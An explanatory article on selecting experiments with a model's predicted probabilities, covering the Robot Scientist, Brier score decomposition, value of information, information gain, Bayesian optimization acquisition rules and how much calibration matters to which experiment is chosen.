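# Choosing the next experiment by a model's probabilities, and how much calibration adds

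## What does it mean to choose an experiment by probability, and what is a calibrated probability?

Experiment selection is the task of deciding which of many possible experiments to run when money, time or equipment allows only a few of them. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical problem in materials research. It has 5 to 15 adjustable quantities, such as composition, temperature and annealing time, and each trial takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. Researchers end up exploring less than 0.1% of the feasible designs.

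One way to choose the next experiment is to have a statistical model predict the outcome of every candidate with probabilities, and to use those probabilities to choose which to run. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning, and statisticians call it Bayesian experimental design. It is usually called Bayesian optimization when the aim is to find the best setting of some costly process. All of these methods depend on the model's probabilities being roughly *calibrated*, which means that about 80% of the events given a probability of 80% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Better probabilities may well reduce the number of experiments needed. But a study that reports such a reduction may have improved the calibration of the probabilities, their ranking of the candidates, or the rule for turning them into a choice, and many studies change more than one of these at once.

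### The selection loop

The loop starts with a pool of experiments not yet run. A surrogate model, fitted to the results so far, gives each experiment in the pool a probability for each possible outcome (or a range, if the result is a number). An acquisition rule turns each prediction into a single score. The simplest rule scores an experiment by its probability of success; others raise the score for uncertainty or subtract the experiment's price. The laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score and updates the model with the result, which may change the predictions for the rest of the pool. In Yu and colleagues' version, the loop repeats until the searchers meet their objective or run out of resources.

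The Robot Scientist, described in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004), was an early system that ran this loop on real laboratory equipment. It had to work out which yeast gene codes for which enzyme in the pathway that makes the aromatic amino acids. The robot took mutant yeast that lacked one gene and could not grow on a basic medium, added one or two chemicals from the pathway, and checked whether growth came back. In an example from *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009), a mutant that grows when fed prephenate but not chorismate probably lacks the enzyme that turns chorismate into prephenate.

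The answers were already known, so this was a test of the method. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had eight mutants and nine chemicals, so there were 360 possible experiments using one or two chemicals each. Running all of them would have taken more than 180 days, so the team capped the search at five rounds, or about ten days. On a relative price scale, the cheapest chemical cost 10 and the most expensive cost 9,375.

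Each candidate hypothesis, for instance that a given gene codes for a given enzyme, had a probability. The program derived it from how compactly the hypothesis accounted for the growth results so far. Finding the cheapest possible sequence of trials is computationally intractable, so the program looked one trial ahead and approximated the rest. King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, give the estimate, which for a trial *t* amounts to

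$$C_t + \bar{C}\,\big[\,p(t)\,J_{\text{growth}} + (1-p(t))\,J_{\text{no growth}}\,\big]$$

Here $C_t$ is the price of the trial and $\bar{C}$ is the average price of the trials that would remain. The probability of growth, $p(t)$, is the sum of the probabilities of all hypotheses that predict growth. Each $J$ is roughly the number of further yes-or-no trials needed to identify the right hypothesis among those that survive the result. (A hypothesis with probability 1/8 takes about three, since a trial that splits the hypotheses evenly rules out half of them.) The robot ran the trial with the lowest total. A cheap trial that divides the hypotheses evenly therefore has a low total, while an expensive one is worth running only if it saves several later trials.

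King and colleagues compared this rule with two that ignore probabilities. It cost a third as much as always running the cheapest remaining trial, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The robot achieved these savings even though its growth readings were about 25% noise. Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists tried the same task in initial trials, and the best of them needed about as many rounds as the robot to reach a given accuracy. The cost comparison shows the benefit of using probabilities and prices together, rather than prices alone or neither. It doesn't show how much calibration contributed, if anything, because the study didn't test the same rule with corrected probabilities.

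### Ten forecasts, four forecasters

Suppose a laboratory has ten candidate experiments, of which five would succeed, and four forecasters each state a probability of success for all ten.

| Experiment | Succeeds? | Constant | Lowball | Measured | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | yes | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
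| 4 | yes | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | no | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 6 | yes | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 7 | no | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | no | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 9 | no | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 10 | no | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| *Brier score* | | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.160 | 0.183 |
| *Calibration part* | | 0 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.023 |
| *Discrimination part* | | 0 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
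| *AUROC* | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Constant always states the base rate, the overall share of successes. Half of the events it gives a 50% chance happen, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it is no help in choosing experiments because its forecasts give no reason to run one before another. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses rain forecasts to make the same point, that calibration cannot be the only test of a prediction.

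Lowball has the opposite problem. Its numbers are badly off, since every event given 20% happens and no event given 10% does, but each success has a higher number than each failure. The ability to rank events above non-events is called *discrimination*, and it is commonly measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly drawn success has a higher forecast than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, stress that the AUROC stays the same under any transformation that keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it does not measure calibration. A laboratory that ran the five experiments with the highest numbers would get five successes from Lowball, four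 from Measured, and two or three on average from Constant.

Lowball is an exaggerated example, but milder cases exist. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that each of a set of biological hypotheses was true. Half were true by construction. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. But their Brier scores (defined below) were not significantly better than always answering 50% would give, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, though the word more often means that probabilities are too close to 50%.

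Measured and Bold rank the experiments identically, but events that Bold gives a 95% probability happen 80% of the time, and events it gives 5% happen 20% of the time. Bold is *overconfident*, meaning its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the outcomes justify. It is also *sharper* than Measured, because sharpness is how far forecasts are from the base rate, whether or not that distance is justified. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. By that standard, Measured is better than both Constant and Bold.

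(Ten forecasts are far too few to establish any of this in practice. If five experiments each truly have an 80% chance, exactly four succeed only 41% of the time, so a well-calibrated forecaster would usually look a little off.)

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. Its main attraction is that it rewards honesty. If an event truly has probability *p* and a forecaster states *x*, the expected score is

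$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = p(1-p) + (x-p)^2,$$

which is smallest when $x = p$. A score with this property, that stating the true probability gives the best expected value, is a *proper scoring rule*. The logarithmic score is another. It charges minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so a single event that a forecaster had declared impossible makes the score infinite.

The table shows the trouble with relying on the Brier score alone. Lowball, who ranks perfectly, scores worse than Constant, who cannot rank at all. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) complains that machine-learning practitioners routinely report the score whole, although weather forecasters have for decades used a way to take it apart, due to Murphy in 1973. Put forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. If group *k* has $n_k$ forecasts of $q_k$, of which a share $\bar{y}_k$ come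 true, and $\bar{y}$ is the overall share among all *N* forecasts, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (q_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration part measures error, so smaller is better, while the discrimination part is subtracted, so larger is better. The uncertainty part depends only on how common the event is, and equals 0.25 for all four forecasters. Bold's forecasts miss the observed share by 0.15 in both groups, which squares to 0.0225. The observed shares of 0.8 and 0.2 are each 0.3 from the overall share of 0.5, which squares to 0.09. The total is 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25, or about 0.183. Some works use a two-part version, such as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021), which merges discrimination and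 uncertainty into one term called refinement.

Dimitriadis and colleagues apply a close variant of this split to four services' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean space weather agency's forecasts were well calibrated (an error of 0.007) but discriminated poorly (0.035). Forecasts from Trinity College Dublin were the worst calibrated of the four (0.034) but discriminated better (0.052). The Korean forecasts had the better Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, where lower is better. Without the calibration error, the order reverses, with about 0.159 for Dublin and 0.176 for Korea. An order-preserving correction fitted on labelled cases can reduce calibration error afterwards, but it cannot add discrimination.

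### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. A point below it means that events happened less often than the forecaster stated, and a point above it means they happened more often. Overconfidence typically produces a curve flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left, where the forecaster called events nearly impossible, and below it on the right. Bold's two points, at (0.05, 0.20) and (0.95, 0.80), show this pattern. Constant has only one point, which lies on the diagonal, and a histogram of the forecasts underneath the diagram makes Constant's lack of sharpness obvious.

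Most models state a different probability for nearly every case, so we have to group the forecasts into bins before counting frequencies, and the choice of bins can greatly change the resulting curve. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted observed frequency against stated probability for 86 daily rain forecasts at Niamey in Niger, and got drastically different curves with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. They propose fitting the best curve that never decreases, which sets the bins automatically. For the European weather centre's forecasts at the same site, the fitted curve is flat at 48% for stated chances of rain between about 40% and 81%. By this estimate, rain was as likely after a forecast of 45% as after one of 80%. With so few cases, some of that flatness could be chance, and they add bands around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly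 calibrated forecaster's curve would stray from it.

### Ranges for numerical results

Many experiments return a number, such as a yield or a binding strength, and the surrogate model predicts a range for it. Calibration then means *coverage*, so an 80% range should contain the true result 80% of the time (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2023, *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*). Full calibration requires that, for every share *p*, the result falls below the model's predicted *p*-quantile in a share *p* of cases. Sharpness here means how narrow the ranges are. An overconfident model's ranges are too narrow, so results fall outside them too often.

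A forecaster that predicts ranges can also be calibrated but useless. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each case has its own mean, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the result varies around the case's mean, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows each case's mean and gives an 80% range that extends 1.28 either side of it. A second forecaster knows only the long-run record and always gives the same range, 1.81 either side of zero. Both forecasters' ranges contain the result 80% of the time. But in an experiment-selection loop, the second forecaster would predict the same range for every candidate, so its predictions couldn't help choose between them.

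Coverage can also be right by accident, when errors cancel. Gneiting and colleagues discuss an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill in which each forecast comes at random from one of three flawed sources: one is half a unit too high, one is half a unit too low, and one has a spread that is 30% too wide. Every individual forecast is wrong, but observed coverage is within about a third of a percentage point of stated coverage at every level. Good average coverage is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities are right for the particular experiments an acquisition rule picks.

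### What counts as efficient

Studies of experiment selection measure improvement in several ways. Some count the experiments, days or dollars needed to reach a target, such as 80% accuracy. Screening studies aim to find as many working candidates, or hits, as possible, so they count hits for a given budget. Work on Bayesian optimization usually reports *regret*, the gap between the best achievable result and the best one the search found, which can be calculated only if the best achievable result is already known. Studies of hypothesis testing often measure how many bits an experiment removes from the entropy, or uncertainty, of the belief about a hypothesis. Moving a belief from 50% to certainty removes one bit.

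These measures can't be converted into one another. Even within one study, the fastest method may not be the least expensive. In *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics* (2001), Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues simulated the selection program that later drove the Robot Scientist. The program took 4 days to reach 80% accuracy, compared with 6 for random choice and 10 for choosing the cheapest experiment first, but choosing the cheapest first spent less on chemicals. Hit counts depend heavily on the share of hits in the pool. If half the candidates are hits, perfect ranking can at most double the yield of random choice, but if one in a hundred is a hit, it can raise the yield up to a hundredfold. A twofold improvement may therefore be the best possible result or a poor one.

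Igoe and colleagues tested a method that picked experiments from pools of 16 by expected information gain, using a model trained for calibration. They report the same runs on two measures. On the first, information gained from the first experiment, the method averaged 0.155 bits, which is 2.5 times the 0.062 bits for the best prompted language model and nearly seven times the 0.023 bits for random choice. On the second, the number of experiments needed to reach a given level of belief in the right answer, it needed 30–40% fewer than random choice and only slightly fewer than a prompted Opus 5. The advantage is smaller on the second measure partly because the first covers only the first experiment, and by the sixteenth every method has seen the same results.

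Another weakness of bits is that they measure a change in belief, and the new belief may be wrong. Suppose an experiment moves a forecaster from 50% to 80%, and 80% is the correct probability. The gain is 0.28 bits. An overconfident forecaster who moves from 50% to 95% on the same evidence gains 0.71 bits, despite having learned nothing more. An overconfident method can therefore seem more efficient than it is when its bits are computed from its own beliefs. Igoe and colleagues limit this problem by using a single belief model to compute the bits for every method.

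## How is the worth of an experiment computed from probabilities?

A laboratory can count the hits, bits and dollars from an experiment only after running it. To choose an experiment, it has to estimate them beforehand, using only the surrogate model's probabilities. The right formula depends on the goal. Deciding whether to make a compound, learning how a reaction works and searching for the highest possible yield each require a different one.

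### The value of information

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst, worked out the decision case in 1966. In his example, a construction company is bidding for a government contract that goes to the lowest bidder. How much should it pay a spy to reveal the lowest competing bid? Howard's answer was the profit the company can expect if it sees that bid before naming its own, minus the profit it can expect if it bids now. In general, if action *a* has payoff $u(a)$ and an experiment has result *y*, the *value of information* is

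$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

The first term is the expected value of the best action for each possible result, averaged over the results. The second is the expected value of the best action available now. The difference can't be negative, because the company is free to ignore the spy. But it is zero if every possible result would lead to the same action, even if the result would greatly change the company's beliefs.

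The value is in the same units as the payoff, so the laboratory can subtract the price of the experiment from it. This assumes that the laboratory cares only about the average payoff. For risk-averse people, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two other measures: the rise in expected utility and the most one should pay for the information.

### Which candidates are worth testing first?

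The formula becomes very simple when a candidate either works or doesn't. *CrystalJev* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses it for hypothetical crystals, which are either stable or not. A fast model gives each crystal a probability *p* of being stable. The laboratory can then try to make the crystal, drop it, or run a slower, more accurate calculation before deciding.

Let a hit be worth 1 and an attempt cost *c*, as a fraction of a hit. An attempt made now is worth $p - c$ on average and dropping the candidate is worth 0, so the best decision now is worth $\max(p-c,\,0)$. A test changes the probability from *p* to some new value $p'$, after which the best decision is worth $\max(p'-c,\,0)$. The value of the test, before its price, is therefore

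$$\text{VOI}(p) = \mathbb{E}[\max(p'-c,\,0)] - \max(p-c,\,0)$$

To see how large this can get, suppose the test is perfect. If *p* is below *c*, the laboratory would otherwise have dropped the candidate. With probability *p* the test reveals a hit, which the laboratory then attempts for a gain of $1-c$, so the test is worth $p(1-c)$. If *p* is above *c*, the laboratory would have made the attempt anyway. With probability $1-p$ the test reveals a failure and saves the cost *c*, so it is worth $(1-p)c$. In each case the expression that applies is the smaller of the two, and an imperfect test can't be worth more than a perfect one. So

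$$0 \le \text{VOI}(p) \le \min\{\,p(1-c),\ (1-p)c\,\}$$

Both limits rely on $p'$ being equal to *p* on average, as it is when the probabilities are calibrated.

A test that costs *k* can be worth running only if both expressions are larger than *k*, which means that *p* must lie between $k/(1-c)$ and $1-k/c$. Suppose an attempt costs half the value of a hit ($c = 0.5$) and a test costs a tenth ($k = 0.1$). The range is then 0.2 to 0.8. A candidate with a 95% chance of success falls outside it, because even a perfect test would find a failure only 5% of the time, saving 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 on average, a quarter of the test's cost. At 50%, a perfect test is worth 0.25, or 0.15 after subtracting its cost. The laboratory should therefore attempt the 95% candidate without testing it and spend the testing budget on the 50% one.

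This is why the most probable candidate is often the wrong one to test. Screening programmes commonly send their top-ranked candidates to the next, slower stage first, but that stage is least likely to change the decision about those candidates. When the budget was small, testing Kang and colleagues' crystals in that order gained almost none of the available benefit.

The bound is highest at $p = c$, where it equals $c(1-c)$. If the test costs more than that, no candidate is worth testing. If an attempt costs 0.1 of the value of a hit, for example, the bound never exceeds 0.09, and making the attempt is better than paying 0.1 for a test.

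Real tests are sometimes wrong, which narrows the range of probabilities where testing is worth the price. A test might give the right answer 80% of the time, both for hits and for non-hits. At $p = 0.5$, a positive result raises the probability to 0.8 and a negative one lowers it to 0.2. The laboratory goes ahead only after a positive result, so the test is worth 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a perfect test. At $p = 0.9$, a positive result gives 0.97 and a negative one gives 0.69. Both are above 0.5, so the laboratory would go ahead either way and the test is worth nothing. At a price of 0.1, this test is worth buying only for candidates with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6.

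Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability, its risks to the patient, and the benefits and risks of treatment.

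### Expected information gain

Often there is no decision waiting, or nobody can put a price on the possible mistakes. In 1956 the statistician Lindley proposed a measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". It is the expected fall in entropy about some unknown $\theta$, such as which of several hypotheses is true:

$$\text{EIG} = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H[\theta \mid y]\big]$$

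For a yes-or-no hypothesis with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The expected gain can also be written the other way round, as Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, set out:

$$\text{EIG} = H[y] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y \mid \theta]\big]$$

The first term is how uncertain the result is, and the second is the noise in the experiment, which is how uncertain the result would still be if we knew $\theta$.

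This version makes the 80% test easy to work out. Someone who knew whether the hypothesis was true would still be unsure whether the test would get it right, so the noise is $h(0.8)$, or 0.722 bits. If the hypothesis has a starting probability of 0.5, positive and negative results are equally likely, so the result has an entropy of 1 bit and the expected gain is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. If the starting probability is 0.9, the chance of a positive result is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The result then has an entropy of 0.827 bits, and the expected gain is about 0.105 bits. These gains are averages, and a single result can increase uncertainty about the hypothesis. In the second case, a negative result, which comes up 26% of the time, lowers the hypothesis's probability from 0.9 to 0.69 and raises its entropy from 0.47 to 0.89 bits.

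With attempts again costing half a hit, the two measures compare as follows.

| Starting probability | Best action now | Value of a perfect test | Value of the 80% test | Expected gain from the 80% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | drop | 0.05 | 0 | 0.105 bits |
| 0.3 | drop | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.236 bits |
| 0.5 | either | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.278 bits |
| 0.7 | attempt | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.236 bits |
| 0.9 | attempt | 0.05 | 0 | 0.105 bits |

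At 0.1 and 0.9, the 80% test provides information but doesn't change the decision. Both measures are highest at 0.5 in this table because I assumed that an attempt uses resources worth half a hit.

Suppose each attempt uses resources worth 0.8 of a hit. A perfect test is then worth 0.16 of a hit for a candidate with a 0.8 probability of being a hit, and 0.10 for one with a probability of 0.5, even though the information gain is greatest at 0.5.

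Murphy (2026) notes in *Model Discovery Agent* that information gain is a special case of the value of information. A laboratory that maximises information gain acts as though its only task were to state a probability for the hypothesis, with the logarithmic score as its payoff. The best expected score is then minus the entropy, so the value of seeing a result first is exactly the expected fall in entropy.

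A laboratory still has to choose what to gain information about. Murphy's system looks for the equation that governs a chemical reaction. It can set seven inputs, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of the chemicals, and it picks the experiment expected to distinguish best between the candidate equations. But Murphy judges the system on how well it forecasts new experiments, so information about the equation is a stand-in for forecasting accuracy. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) warns that such stand-ins can fail, because uncertainty about a model's parameters needn't match uncertainty about the predictions someone wants. For example, a laboratory that only works at body temperature could end up running experiments near freezing, where the parameters are least certain. Rainforth and colleagues point out that the formula works for almost any quantity,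 including future predictions or the location of a function's peak.

### Why the most uncertain result is not the most informative

Choosing the experiment whose result is hardest to predict can select one that provides no information, because this rule keeps only the first term, $H[y]$, and leaves out the noise. For example, an assay with a contaminated reagent might come out positive half the time whatever is in the sample. Its result has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no result, but all of that is noise, so the expected gain is zero.

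*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes how the shortcut fails in practice. It keeps selecting points where the observations are noisy, or points close to the boundary between two classes, and doesn't distinguish noise from uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. The full formula favours experiments where the overall prediction is uncertain but each hypothesis alone makes a confident prediction, which means that the hypotheses disagree. If every experiment in the pool is equally noisy, the second term is constant and the shortcut gives the same ranking as the full formula.

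*Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, 2026) reports games of 20 Questions in which a language model, Mistral-Large, had to identify a celebrity. It succeeded 91% of the time when it chose questions by estimated information gain and 68% when it chose them by the uncertainty of the answer, with the rest of the method unchanged.

The second form of the equation also takes less computing. Houlsby and colleagues note that it needs only the current model, while the first form needs a separate update of the model for every possible result of every candidate. The calculation is quick for yes-or-no results but can be slow for results on a continuous scale, because each simulated result needs its own further round of simulation to estimate how likely it is. Rainforth and colleagues give a convergence rate for the basic form of this nested simulation,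 which implies that cutting the typical error tenfold takes about a thousand times the computing, compared with a hundred times for an ordinary simulation.

### Searching for the best result

The goal of Bayesian optimization is a high number, such as a yield, and information matters only if it helps reach that goal. *Active Inference with People* (2026) calls it a poor choice to pick the candidate with the highest predicted result each time. A good candidate with one unlucky early result might never be tested again. Yu and colleagues describe the alternative as a balance between exploitation, or testing candidates with high predicted results, and exploration, or testing where the model's predictions are uncertain.

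Four common rules set that balance in different ways. Suppose the surrogate model predicts a normal distribution for each candidate *x*, with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. Let $f^*$ be the best result so far, let $z = (\mu(x) - f^*)/\sigma(x)$, and let $\Phi$ and $\phi$ be the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal.

*Probability of improvement* is the chance of beating the best result so far:

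$$\text{PI}(x) = \Phi(z)$$

Probability of improvement doesn't measure how large the improvement would be, so it tends to pick small, safe steps. It suits a laboratory that needs to pass a fixed threshold, which then replaces $f^*$.

*Expected improvement* weighs each possible improvement by its size, counting anything below $f^*$ as zero:

$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\max(y - f^*,\,0)] = (\mu(x) - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\phi(z)$$

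Expected improvement is also a value of information. If measurements are exact and the laboratory will use the best recipe it has tested, one more test changes the value of that recipe from $f^*$ to the larger of $f^*$ and *y*. Expected improvement is the average of that change. The rule therefore suits a search for the single best result, and strictly speaking it is optimal only for the last experiment.

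The *upper confidence bound* scores each candidate by an optimistic estimate:

$$\text{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

The upper confidence bound uses the mean and the spread but not the best result so far. The user sets the constant $\beta$, which controls the amount of exploration. The rule is popular for long searches in which every trial's result counts, because theorists can prove limits on its total regret.

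*Thompson sampling* has no score in the usual sense. The program draws one complete function $\tilde f$ at random from those the model considers plausible, and tests the candidate that is best according to that draw:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x \tilde f(x), \qquad \tilde f \sim p(f \mid \text{data})$$

Each candidate's chance of selection equals the model's probability that it is the best one. The rule uses the whole prediction, including how the results of different candidates are correlated. It is useful when a laboratory runs many experiments in parallel, since separate draws usually select different candidates. Like the upper confidence bound, it suits searches that need good results along the way.

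Suppose the best yield so far is 70% and there are three candidates left, with predictions that are independent of each other.

| Candidate | Predicted yield (mean ± standard deviation) | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound ($\beta = 2$) | Chance of selection by Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 ± 1 | **0.84** | 1.1 | 73 | 29% |
| B | 72 ± 5 | 0.66 | **3.2** | 82 | **47%** |
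| C | 66 ± 10 | 0.34 | 2.3 | **86** | 24% |

The three scoring rules pick three different candidates from identical predictions. Probability of improvement picks A, which will probably beat the record by about a point. The upper confidence bound picks C, which will probably fail but might reach the eighties. (That choice depends on C's stated spread, and with ± 5 in place of ± 10 the rule would pick B.)

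None of these scores reflects whether anyone can make the candidate. Yu and colleagues describe AntBO, a system for designing antibodies. The highest-scoring sequences may have an impossible chemical charge or repeats that nobody can manufacture, so AntBO maximises its score only over sequences similar to antibodies already known to be practical.

### Finding as many hits as possible

In a screening study, the tenth hit is worth as much as the first. Researchers call this kind of search *active search*. Each experiment is itself an attempt, so a positive result immediately counts as a hit, and the earlier argument against testing the most probable candidate no longer applies. With one experiment left, the most probable candidate is the right choice.

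With two left, it may not be. The expected number of hits from testing *x* first is

$$p(x) + \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_{x' \ne x}\, p(x' \mid y)\Big]$$

where the second term is the chance of success of the best remaining candidate once the first result is in. Suppose compound S has a 60% chance of working and is unlike anything else in the pool. Compounds R1 and R2 each have a 50% chance but are close relatives, so that if one works the other has a 90% chance, and if one fails the other has a 10% chance. Testing S first and then R1 gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 hits on average. Testing R1 first gives 0.5, plus 0.9 if it works (by going on to R2) or 0.6 if it fails (by going back to S). That comes to 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 1.25 hits.

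R1's advantage comes entirely from what its result would reveal about R2. The advantage would be larger if R1 had more relatives and the budget were large enough to test them. As the budget grows, the exact calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. A common shortcut is to assume that the laboratory will run all its remaining experiments at once after the next result, which replaces the second term with the expected sum of the highest remaining probabilities. Under this rule, exploration decreases automatically as the budget runs out.

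### Looking one step ahead or several

Most of the rules above, as usually applied, score each experiment as though it were the last. *PASOA* (2024), which describes a method for choosing experiments in sequence, calls this approach greedy or myopic. The greedy approach still adapts, since each result updates the model before the next choice, but it does not account for how one experiment may make a later one more useful.

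The crystal problem provides an example. Attempts cost 0.5, and a candidate has an 80% chance of success. The laboratory has a quick test that is right 80% of the time and costs 0.02, and a perfect but slow test that costs 0.1. Looking one step ahead, the quick test is worth nothing. A positive result leaves the decision to attempt unchanged, and a negative result lowers the probability to exactly 0.5, where attempting and dropping are equally good. But a candidate at 0.5 is the ideal case for the slow test, which would be worth 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 there. A negative result comes up 32% of the time, so the quick test is really worth 0.32 × 0.15 = 0.048, more than twice its price. Kang and colleagues include this kind of look-ahead when a slower calculation can follow, by replacing the value of deciding now with

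$$V(p) = \max\{\,0,\ \ p - c,\ \ p(1-c) - k\,\}$$

The three terms correspond to dropping the candidate, attempting it, and spending *k* on the slow test, then attempting the candidate only if the answer is yes.

A greedy rule can also fail when the goal is information. Suppose the question is whether two bacterial cultures carry the same variant of a gene, and each culture is equally likely to carry either of two variants. Sequencing one culture provides no information about the question, but sequencing both answers it. Because a greedy rule scores experiments one at a time, it gives the first sequencing run a score of zero and ranks it below any experiment expected to yield even a hundredth of a bit.

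But full planning is rarely possible. With 100 candidates and yes-or-no results, looking one step ahead means considering 200 combinations of experiment and result, two steps means 39,600, and three means nearly 7.8 million. Houlsby and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, but that theorists have shown the greedy rule can be close to optimal. Those guarantees generally require diminishing returns, meaning that an experiment never becomes more informative after others have been done, and the two cultures don't meet that condition.

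Planning in advance can reduce the computation needed during an experiment. *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) trains a neural network on simulated sequences of experiments to maximise the information gained from the whole sequence. During the real experiment, the network takes the results so far and outputs the next design, without updating the model or computing information gain at each step. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) also trains a network on cumulative information gain, so that its choices take later experiments into account. According to *Step-DAD* (2025), such methods are preferable to the traditional loop because one-step choices lead to worse designs overall and the loop's calculations are often too slow for real-time use.

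However, *PASOA* reports that look-ahead methods add complexity and do not always perform better than greedy ones, in its own experiments or in earlier work. Planning several steps ahead also depends on the probabilities the model would give after experiments that haven't been run yet, so errors in the model can affect the plan at every step.

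## When does a miscalibrated probability change which experiment is run?

A wrong probability affects the selection loop only if it changes which experiment the laboratory runs or when it stops. Many errors change neither. Whether an error does depends on what the selection rule compares the probability with.

### Taking the highest probability

Suppose every experiment costs the same and the laboratory runs the one with the highest predicted probability of success. If *g* is any strictly increasing function, then $g(p_i) > g(p_j)$ exactly when $p_i > p_j$. Replacing every probability *p* with $g(p)$ therefore keeps the same candidate at the top and the same ten in the top ten. The two forecasters Measured and Bold ranked ten experiments identically, so a laboratory would choose the same experiments with either set of forecasts, and correcting Bold's overconfidence would not change its choices.

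Kang and colleagues tested eight models on newly generated crystals, of which 5.7% turned out to be stable. All eight overestimated that share, by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points, but they ranked the crystals well, with AUROCs of 0.931 to 0.971. Correcting the probabilities without changing their order would leave any shortlist drawn from such a ranking unchanged and only lower the number of hits the laboratory expects from it.

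Calibration scores can change a lot without changing which experiment is chosen, when the choice depends only on how the probabilities rank the options. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared five order-preserving versions of the same probabilities from language-model agents, including one that compressed every probability into the range 0.4 to 0.6. The ranking measures were identical by construction because they were computed from a single fixed score per run, but the logarithmic score varied by 5.7 nats (units of natural logarithm).

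Not every recalibration method preserves the order of the candidates. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) classifies the common methods by whether they do. Platt scaling fits a strictly increasing S-shaped curve, so it leaves every ranking unchanged. Isotonic regression, the never-decreasing fit used earlier for the Niamey rain forecasts, can create ties because it can have flat stretches like the one found there. A laboratory would then have to pick among the tied candidates at random, unless it used the original probabilities to break the ties. Histogram binning replaces each forecast with the success rate of its bin, so it can reorder candidates.

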